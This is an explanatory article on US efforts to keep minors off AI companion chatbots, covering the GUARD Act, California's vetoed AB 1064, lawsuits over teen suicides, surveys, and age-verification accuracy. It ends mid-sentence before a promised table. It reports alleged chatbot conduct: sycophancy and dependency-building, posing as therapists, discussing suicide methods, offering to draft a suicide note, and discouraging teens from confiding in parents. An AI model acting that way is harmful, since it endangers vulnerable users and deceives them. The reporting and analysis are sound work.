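# Banning AI companion chatbots for minors: the GUARD Act and related proposals

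## The harms lawmakers are responding to, and the evidence for them

A companion chatbot simulates a continuing personal or emotional relationship with its user, who may treat it as a friend, romantic partner, confidant or fictional character. Well-known examples include Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. Since 2025, US lawmakers have tried to keep people under 18 from using them. The best-known federal attempt is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced in October 2025. That same month, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a state bill, AB 1064.

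Making the case for a ban at the bill's launch, Senator Josh Hawley said that more than seventy percent of American children use these products, and that the chatbots win their trust with "fake empathy" and encourage suicide (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). There is good evidence that many teenagers use chatbots. There is much less evidence that chatbots cause serious harm, or of how often they do, and a good deal of it comes from lawsuits that no court has decided.

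### How a chatbot becomes a companion

A chatbot's language model produces one reply at a time from the text it is given. The feeling of a relationship comes from what the developer adds to the model. A persona, usually a block of hidden instructions, gives the chatbot a name, a history and a manner of speaking. A memory system stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model, so the chatbot can bring up a quarrel with a parent that a teenager mentioned the day before. Training and instructions also make the replies warmer and more agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy when it is excessive. A teenager who confides in the chatbot gets an approving answer at once, at any hour, often with a reference to something they confided before, which gives them reason to confide more.

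Younger adolescents seem to like chatbots that write like a friend. In *"I am here for you"*, Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot conversation about everyday social problems, one in which the chatbot wrote like a friend and one in which it was open about being a machine and kept to information. The adolescents tended to prefer the friendlier version, and those who did reported more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and peers, than those who preferred the other. They only read transcripts, so the experiment measured the style's appeal and not attachment to a chatbot, but the results suggest that the style appeals most to children who are already struggling.

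None of these features is unique to companion services. ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI does not sell mainly as a companion, can also remember, sympathise and flatter. Lawyers suing OpenAI have made this the centre of their case. In a memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they blame psychological dependency on stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going and round-the-clock availability. These are allegations, but the same description of how a companion works would fit Character.AI equally well. A ban limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss the chatbot in one of the two best-known deaths.

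### The lawsuits

The first of those deaths was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in February 2024. Dawn reported that his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Google had by then rehired the founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of them proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

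A filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement between Garcia and all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Those cases came from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and none of the documents gave the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and allowed 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A settlement is not an admission, and no judge or jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and regulatory pressures among other reasons.

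Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, and the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending. They say their son first used ChatGPT for homework and that over several months it became his "suicide coach", a phrase Courthouse News quotes from the complaint. They allege that it discussed methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. One reply they cite suggested that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, whereas the chatbot had seen everything and was "Still your friend", according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*. The parents also allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged his messages for self-harm but no action followed. Their *First Amended Complaint* sets out seven causes of action: design defect and failure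 to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, as well as unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which pursues the claims Adam would have had.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that Raine had described suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT, that he had told it people around him ignored his cries for help, and that it had directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times (summarised in Claims Journal, 2025). It also blamed misuse, since its terms forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites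 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

Outsiders cannot easily check either account because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company complained that the parents had quoted selectively, and by December it reported that the family wanted only part of the transcripts to stay sealed. On the day of the suit, a spokesperson conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025). This admission deserves more weight than OpenAI's other statements because it runs against the company's interest, and it is relevant to companion chatbots because they are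 meant for long exchanges.

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court joined *Raine* with eleven other suits, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. By August the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, was appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More families have sued since, and in October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old.

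Such lawsuits can document in detail what a chatbot wrote to one child, which no survey can do. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, and on their own they cannot establish whether the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and among so many people some will die by suicide whatever a chatbot writes. The victims are also not all minors. The lawyers' motion described eight cases, five of them over deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy, in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), listed the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so a rule that protected only minors would have covered two of the five.

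### Meta's guidelines and the Senate hearing

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on a leaked document from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. The company confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

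Hawley opened an investigation the next day and demanded that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hand over the drafts of the standards and the names of those responsible. Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic talk with teenagers and the subjects of self-harm and eating disorders. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. The standards are stronger evidence than a complaint, since Meta wrote them and admitted to them. But they are evidence of what the company would tolerate, not of how many children had such conversations or what happened to those children.

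On 16 September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee. Three parents and two experts testified, but nobody from the companies did. Garcia said the chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist, and had never told Sewell that it was not human and that he should talk to a person. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her son, who has autism, began to harm himself after using Character.AI and was now living in a treatment centre. Matthew Raine told the senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times to his son Adam, six times as often as Adam had. That count comes from the same conversations as OpenAI's "more than 100" referrals, and may well include replies urging Adam to get help. OpenAI's figure leaves out whatever else the chatbot wrote.

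The experts testified about the general risk. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association argued that adolescents are unusually sensitive to social approval and learn to handle friendship by having disagreements and repairing them, which a chatbot that always agrees does not let them do. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, presented the group's tests and survey. The hearing contributed directly to legislation. Within weeks Hawley was circulating a draft ban, as Axios reported in *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*.

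### Tests and surveys

Common Sense Media published a risk assessment of companion chatbots in April 2025, with psychiatrists from Stanford University's Brainstorm lab. Testers opened accounts as teenagers on Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and similar services and steered the conversations towards sex, self-harm, violence, drugs and isolation. They easily got sexual role-play and dangerous advice. Some chatbots claimed to be real people or discouraged the user from listening to worried friends. Testers could pass the age checks by entering a false birth date. Common Sense Media rated the risk to minors "unacceptable" and recommended that nobody under 18 use such products. It argued that the design was dangerous as well as particular replies, because the products are built to create emotional attachment and adolescents are still learning to tell a simulated bond from a real one.

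Tests like these show that a product can produce harmful replies to a user who appears to be a child, but they don't show how often ordinary teenagers receive such replies. The testers were looking for them, and developers have since changed their products. Common Sense Media also has a stake in the debate because it sponsored California's AB 1064. But researchers at the research institute RAND, who did not have that stake, also found gaps. They put suicide-related questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that all three needed "further refinement", according to Fortune (2025). They asked single questions of models that have since been replaced, so the study provides little evidence about how chatbots respond over months of conversation.

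The usual source for how many teenagers use companions is Common Sense Media's survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which the polling organisation NORC conducted in April and May 2025. Of these teenagers, 72% had used a companion at least once, and 52% did so at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance. Of the users, about a third said they had taken something serious to a chatbot instead of a person, and a similar share had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot wrote. Most users spent more time with real friends than with companions.

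Politicians have quoted such figures loosely. Hawley's "more than seventy percent" of children matches the share of teenagers who had tried a companion at least once. Senator Chris Murphy, a co-sponsor, said at the same launch that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship", about double the survey's figure for social use of any kind. OpenAI, by contrast, says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that average use is under 15 minutes a day (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But a low average could still include a small group of very heavy users, and a teenager who uses ChatGPT for schoolwork may also confide in it.

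A much larger Gallup survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to "Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions" (404 Media, November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

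The survey cannot establish that AI friends make young people lonely, because it recorded friendship with AI and loneliness at the same time. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else, such as depression or bullying at school, may lead to both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to follow the same people over time, or assign some people to use a chatbot and others not to.

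### Studies over time, and experiments

*AI Technology Panic* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on AI at the second, but dependence at the first did not predict worse mental health later. The study covered AI tools in general, not just companions, and included only two surveys. Still, its findings are a direct reason not to read the Gallup correlation as an effect of the chatbots.

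The better experiments have used adults. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so this finding, like a survey's, can't establish that heavy use caused those outcomes.

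Other studies report benefits. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as one with another person, and better than watching videos. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% of them said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Those students were adults who had chosen the product, and nobody can tell what they would have done without it. The same objection applies to the lawsuits, because nobody can observe what Adam Raine would have done without ChatGPT, so it is inconsistent to discount only one kind of testimony. The experiments on adults did not test the lawmakers' main fear, which is that months of attachment to a chatbot harm a 14-year-old in ways that a short conversation does not harm an adult.

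### What officials did under existing law

While the evidence was still unsettled, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies on 11 September 2025 to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, what they tell parents, how they enforce age limits and what they do with the contents of conversations. The answers could include the companies' own records of how minors use these products, which outside researchers lack. They may take a while to become public. The FTC sent similar orders to social media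 companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

In August 2025, soon after the Meta disclosures, 44 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it". In December, dozens wrote again about sycophantic and delusional replies and asked for outside audits and better testing. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

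On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona and seven states with Republican attorneys general (Kansas, Nebraska, Iowa, Montana, Arkansas, West Virginia and Idaho). Each state filed in its own courts, but they coordinated and share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states' main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, to parents in particular, when the company knew otherwise. They also allege that ChatGPT builds dependency through sycophancy and imitation of human feeling, and that OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

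These are mostly consumer protection cases, so the states can concentrate on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, whereas a family suing over a death must show that the chatbot helped to cause it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same theory has already cost Meta $942 million in New Mexico. It predicts that OpenAI will argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis and that its safeguards have improved. The states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, and some also ask for limits on self-improving AI models, as Xinhua reported in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Any such order would bind only OpenAI. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company would rather work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry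 — not just one company".

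## What the GUARD Act and California's AB 1064 would prohibit

The GUARD Act would keep minors off every "AI companion", the bill's term for a companion chatbot, however safe the product is. AB 1064 would have let companies offer minors a companion chatbot only if it met a safety test. Both bills need a definition that separates companion chatbots from ordinary ones, and critics of both have argued mainly that the definitions fail to do this.

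The GUARD Act has two versions. Hawley filed the introduced version on 28 October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee later replaced the whole text with the reported version of 11 May 2026. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), contains both. Some widely repeated criticisms concern the introduced version, and the committee has since addressed some of them.

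### Which products the GUARD Act covers

In both versions, "artificial intelligence chatbot" covers almost any software that accepts open-ended input and generates replies that nobody fully wrote in advance. A tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on topics outside a specified purpose and its output consists of "contextualized replies", a phrase that neither version defines. A shop's assistant that can discuss only returns would probably be exempt, but one built on a general model that will also write a poem on request would not be.

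The company must then decide whether its chatbot is an AI companion. The bill as introduced covered any chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication or, most broadly, "interpersonal or emotional interaction". Almost every modern chatbot gives human-like responses, so in practice whether the bill covered a chatbot depended on its design.

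The reported version covers a chatbot only if it behaves "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". It must also do at least one of the following:

- show persistent affection for the user or attachment to them
- engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user"
- keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

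These extra conditions narrow the definition, but the committee also widened it by dropping the reference to design. Under the introduced version, a company could argue that it had built its chatbot to answer questions and that any friendship was the user's idea. That argument would not work under the reported version, because the definition depends only on how the chatbot behaves.

It is also unclear whether "sustained" describes only the relationship or the emotional interaction too. If only the relationship, a single emotional conversation could be enough; otherwise, only a lasting pattern would count. Committees often explain such wording in a written report, but this committee issued none, according to the *GUARD Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

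### What companies would have to do

The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, under the reported version, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account until its user proved they were an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies would also have to run the same check on new users, repeat it periodically, and bar anyone it identified as a minor. Adults who could not or would not complete the check would also lose access to their accounts.

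Neither version lets a parent consent on a child's behalf. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The bill would not punish that parent, or a teenager who got past the age check, because all its duties and penalties fall on those who offer the chatbots. Neither version gives adults a way to appeal if the check wrongly classifies them as minors.

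Some duties apply to all chatbots, not just companions, and to adult users as well as minors. Chatbots must disclose that they are not human and must not claim to be. They must not pose as therapists, doctors or other licensed professionals. Megan Garcia told senators that her son's chatbot had done so. Chatbots must also tell users, at the start of each conversation and at regular intervals, that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

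The bill would also create two federal crimes, again for all chatbots. A company would commit one only if it knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it, and the punishment is a fine. The committee changed both offences, along with several of the civil rules:

| | Introduced version | Reported version |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
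| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual offence | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct | Offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in such conduct, or erotically describes or simulates it to them |
| Suicide and violence offence | The chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age | The chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit such acts, or homicide |
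| Maximum fine, civil or criminal | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's regulations | Any that are necessary | None that add requirements the Act does not expressly authorise |

The narrower offences may matter more than the higher fines, though the fines have drawn more attention. The reported version's suicide offence would not cover the adults whose deaths feature in the lawsuits against OpenAI. Prosecutors would also find it harder to show that a chatbot "induced" a suicide than that it "encouraged" one, especially if it had discussed methods sympathetically but also recommended a crisis line.

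The US Attorney General could sue for civil penalties, restitution and court orders. The fine applies to "each violation", but neither version specifies whether a company that admits a thousand minors commits one violation or a thousand. The text lets state attorneys general seek only injunctions, so it does not support EFF's statement that state officials could also enforce the fines. It also gives families no new right to sue.

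The GUARD Act would let states keep enforcing any law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users, so it would set a minimum that states could exceed. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, treats this as a defect because companies would still face different laws in different states.

### Progress in Congress

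The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the rewritten bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House companion the same day, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The House bill, H.R. 8623, went to two committees, and Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* shows no further action on it. The Judiciary Committee reported the Senate bill, S. 3062, in May. The bill then went onto the Senate's calendar, which made it eligible for a floor vote but did not schedule one.

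The bill has had support in committee and has 19 cosponsors from both parties, but it has to compete for floor time with other child-safety bills, on which the two chambers disagree. The House passed its own online safety package on 29 June, but differences with the Senate's versions left the outcome unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, while several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

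Senators often attach stalled bills to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. An amendment to this year's bill includes a child-safety measure that Hawley wrote with Senator Richard Durbin, but it is separate from the GUARD Act. It would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms (Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The GUARD Act was still waiting for a floor vote in early December. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but it would get a new number and need a new committee vote.

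### AB 1064's safety test

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, introduced California's bill, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. Its final text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)*, took its definition of a companion chatbot from a New York law. The definition covers chatbots that simulate a lasting humanlike relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering the user to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes customer service bots, internal business tools and systems that a company designs and markets solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

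A company could have offered such a chatbot to a minor only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six harms:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit exchanges
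- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- optimising engagement at the expense of these safeguards.

This standard was stricter than it may look, because it depended on what a chatbot could do. A developer can make harmful replies rare, but ruling them out is much harder because a language model's output varies with the conversation. A court might have read "foreseeably" leniently and accepted a product if the company had tested it and fixed the faults it found, but the bill's text did not guarantee this. The rule on validation was especially demanding. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an official analysis, describes it as a rule against "excessive sycophancy", but the rule itself was not limited to excessive cases.

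A coalition of opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association challenged this rule by asking how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. The Santa example is a fair criticism of the wording. The question about the sick parent is a weaker example, since a chatbot can be kind about an illness without putting the child's wishes ahead of the facts.

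AB 1064 was less strict than the GUARD Act on age checks but stricter on liability. Until 2027, it would have applied only when a company actually knew a user was a minor. After that, the company would have had to reasonably determine that the user was not a minor. The bill would not have frozen any accounts. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. In its veto request, CCIA (2025) warned that private suits would encourage lawyers to stretch the bill's vague terms.

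Bauer-Kahan had already made concessions on the bill. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), amendments of 5 September removed limits on training AI with children's data, whistleblower protections, and rules for a wider class of products. The Senate then passed the bill 31 to 6, and the Assembly gave final approval 60 to 8.

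### Lobbying and the veto

Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported it. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, three industry groups, TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, arguing in digital advertisements, opinion articles and letters that it would cover educational products. TechNet's members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

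Nobody has published a reliable figure for what the companies spent on this one bill. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* found that Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million, with large increases in the second half of the year. Both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on, but the totals also cover their other lobbying. CCIA told the governor that the state could lose up to $40 billion a year in tax receipts, in a worst case where most practical uses of AI became effectively illegal in California or shrank to a tiny group of users. The bill's text contains no restrictions nearly that broad.

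Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. He wrote that he supported its aim, but its restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products it covered. He also wrote that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. The same day he signed SB 243, a narrower bill that lets minors use companion chatbots with safeguards. Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that he had sided with "Big Tech" over bereaved families. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, also blamed industry pressure in the group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) and promised to try again in 2026.

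These replies question Newsom's motives more than his reasoning. Bauer-Kahan's office did address the substance in the California State Assembly's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, where it said the bill was "not going after these learning benefits", only the harmful uses. The Legislature did not override the veto, although both final votes had exceeded the two-thirds majority an override requires, and CalMatters' *AB 1064* lists the bill as failed.

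### Three products under the three texts

Specific examples make it easier to judge whether the definitions cover ordinary chatbots. Suppose a 16-year-old uses three chatbots. The first is a homework helper that answers questions on any school subject, remembers which topics the teenager finds hard and praises good work. The second is a role-play character that acts as a boyfriend, remembers past conversations and asks, without prompting, how the teenager is feeling. The third is a general-purpose chatbot that mostly helps with essays, but over several weeks the teenager has also confided in it about a grandmother's death, and it has remembered this and replied with sympathy.

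| | GUARD Act, introduced version | GUARD Act, reported version | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | Age checks for all users; ban for minors unlikely | No age checks or ban | Not covered |
| Role-play character | Banned for minors | Banned for minors | Allowed if it passes the safety test |
| General-purpose chatbot | Age checks for all users; ban for minors arguable | Age checks and ban for minors, on a literal reading | Covered if it asks about feelings unprompted; must then pass the safety test |

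The homework helper was the critics' favourite example. EFF's *The GUARD Act Isn't Targeting Dangerous AI—It's Blocking Everyday Internet Use*, written about the introduced version in the week of the committee vote, warned that a student could lose access to help with algebra. It argued that a helper that says "good question" might count as facilitating "interpersonal" interaction. This reading of the ban is a stretch, because politeness is very different from simulated friendship. But EFF was right that the introduced version would have required every user of any chatbot to prove their age.

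The reported version removes that requirement for the homework helper, which doesn't simulate a relationship. A tutor with a lasting cartoon persona that chats about the student's day would be a less clear case. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* still repeated the homework objection and the $100,000 fine on the day the committee replaced the text both were based on. AB 1064 would not have covered the homework helper either, because the helper doesn't ask unprompted questions about emotions. TechNet's warning that the bill threatened "AI-driven learning tools" was therefore weak for a tool like this one.

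All three texts cover the role-play character. Under either version of the GUARD Act, the company could not offer it to minors, no matter how safe it made the character. Under AB 1064, the company could have kept its teenage users by showing that the character could not foreseeably turn sexual, encourage self-harm or do anything else on the bill's list. If meeting that condition was impossible in practice, as opponents argued, AB 1064 would also have kept all minors from using the character.

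The critics' case is strongest for general-purpose chatbots. EFF argued in an early post that the introduced version would easily cover ChatGPT. OpenAI could have replied that it did not design ChatGPT for companionship, but the reported version removes that defence. A teenager who talks about a grandmother's death is making an emotional disclosure, and a chatbot that remembers it and offers comfort for weeks is at least arguably simulating an emotional interaction. So although the committee narrowed the definition overall, it may have made it easier to apply to such a chatbot.

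EFF's May 2026 post on the reported version accepts that the bill has improved but objects to the same phrase about emotional disclosures. Its example is a customer service bot that sympathises with a complaint. A bot that can discuss only orders and refunds would probably fall under the exception for narrow tools, so the grieving teenager is a better example. ITIF, also discussing the reported version, goes further and calls it a ban that would keep minors "off chatbots entirely". This misdescribes the text, which lets minors use any chatbot that is not a companion. They could lose access to all chatbots only if companies blocked them for fear of $250,000 fines.

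Under AB 1064, the result depends on whether the chatbot asks unprompted questions about feelings. A chatbot that asks a follow-up question when the teenager mentions the funeral is arguably just responding, but one that opens the next day's homework session by asking how the teenager is coping meets the definition. California's legislators wanted that result. Their analysis states that the bill covers general-purpose chatbots that simulate relationships, including the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case. A company could have tried to avoid the bill by training its chatbot not to raise feelings first, so Newsom's "total ban" was not inevitable. But CCIA was right that "emotion-based" is undefined, and a company could not be sure that its chatbot would never ask such a question.

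Duball reports that Hawley responded to the charge of overreach by saying the GUARD Act does not ban chatbots and still lets companies offer children age-appropriate products for learning and leisure. He called it "very modest" and said that he and his cosponsors had considered going "a lot broader". He is right about homework helpers, but his answer implies that a general-purpose chatbot would need a separate version for minors that declines to talk about grief and refers teenagers to a parent or counsellor. The company would then have to check ages before offering anyone the full version, or make the chatbot less emotionally responsive for everyone.

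Congress could clearly exempt general-purpose chatbots, for example by limiting the definition to products whose main purpose is companionship. A teenager who confided in ChatGPT, as Adam Raine did, would then rely mainly on the law's suicide offence for protection, and that offence applies only after a company has knowingly or recklessly offered a dangerous product.

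## Checking ages and surviving a court challenge

Any law that treats minors differently depends on companies identifying them. The reported version of the GUARD Act requires "reasonable certainty" that a user is an adult but sets no numerical threshold. The U.S. Senate print lists proof from an identity document or a bank, operating system or app store account, and allows any other "commercially reasonable method" that can identify adults.

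### How the methods work and fail

Checking identity documents is the most precise way to establish a user's age. The user photographs a driving licence or passport, and software looks for tampering and reads the birth date. It usually also compares the portrait with a selfie, to stop a child from using a parent's card. The check fails if the forgery is good or a parent helps the child, and it shuts out adults who have no valid document.

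A bank has already seen its customers' documents, so a chatbot company can ask the bank to confirm that an account holder is over 18. A card number alone proves much less, because American teenagers can hold debit cards and many can use a parent's credit card.

Phone makers and app stores can also check age once and pass the result to every app as an age signal. The chatbot company never sees a document, but the signal is based on whoever set up the device, and someone else may be using it. According to Inside Privacy (2026), Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama regulate app stores, while California and Colorado also cover operating systems. Colorado's law, which takes effect in July 2028, requires operating systems to request a user's age at setup, and parents need only enter their child's age. Under the GUARD Act's list, a signal counts only if it derives from verified identification, so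 an age that a parent typed in would probably not be enough.

Face estimation needs no document. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age from a selfie, which the company can then delete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these models on millions of official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, results updated to August 2025) reports that 33 algorithms misjudged the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds in immigration office photographs by an average of 2.2 to 5.9 years, depending on the algorithm.

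Because the errors are that large, a company sets a "challenge age" above 18, often 25, and asks anyone who looks younger for other proof of age. At a challenge age of 25, the algorithms wrongly accepted between 1.9% and 52% of 17-year-olds. A recent one from Yoti, a British age-checking company, accepted 6.7% of 17-year-olds and 1% of 14-year-olds. Its errors also varied by sex and birthplace. It accepted 11% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 0.6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. The technology is improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the lowest error rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7% in May 2026, but it did not give the age group, so the figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones.

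NIST did not test disguises, cosmetics or other tricks, so its figures apply only to users who don't try to fool the check. In July 2025, British users got past Discord's face check by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*.

Companies can also infer age from behaviour, such as what users write about and when they are active. OpenAI began doing this in ChatGPT in January 2026, and adults it misclassifies can correct the mistake with a selfie or an identity document. Most users don't have to take any extra step, but the method needs a record of their activity. The GUARD Act requires verification when a user opens an account, before that record exists, so inference could help only with the later periodic checks.

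### What the errors mean for a million users

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its age check is wrong 5% of the time for both adults and minors. It would block 95,000 minors and admit 5,000, and it would wrongly block 45,000 adults. Although the check is right 95% of the time, adults would make up about a third of the 140,000 people it blocks, because the service has nine adults for every minor.

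Raising the challenge age lets in fewer minors but stops more adults. The Yoti algorithm had error rates close to 5% each way at a challenge age of 22. Applying its NIST results to the same million users gives these figures:

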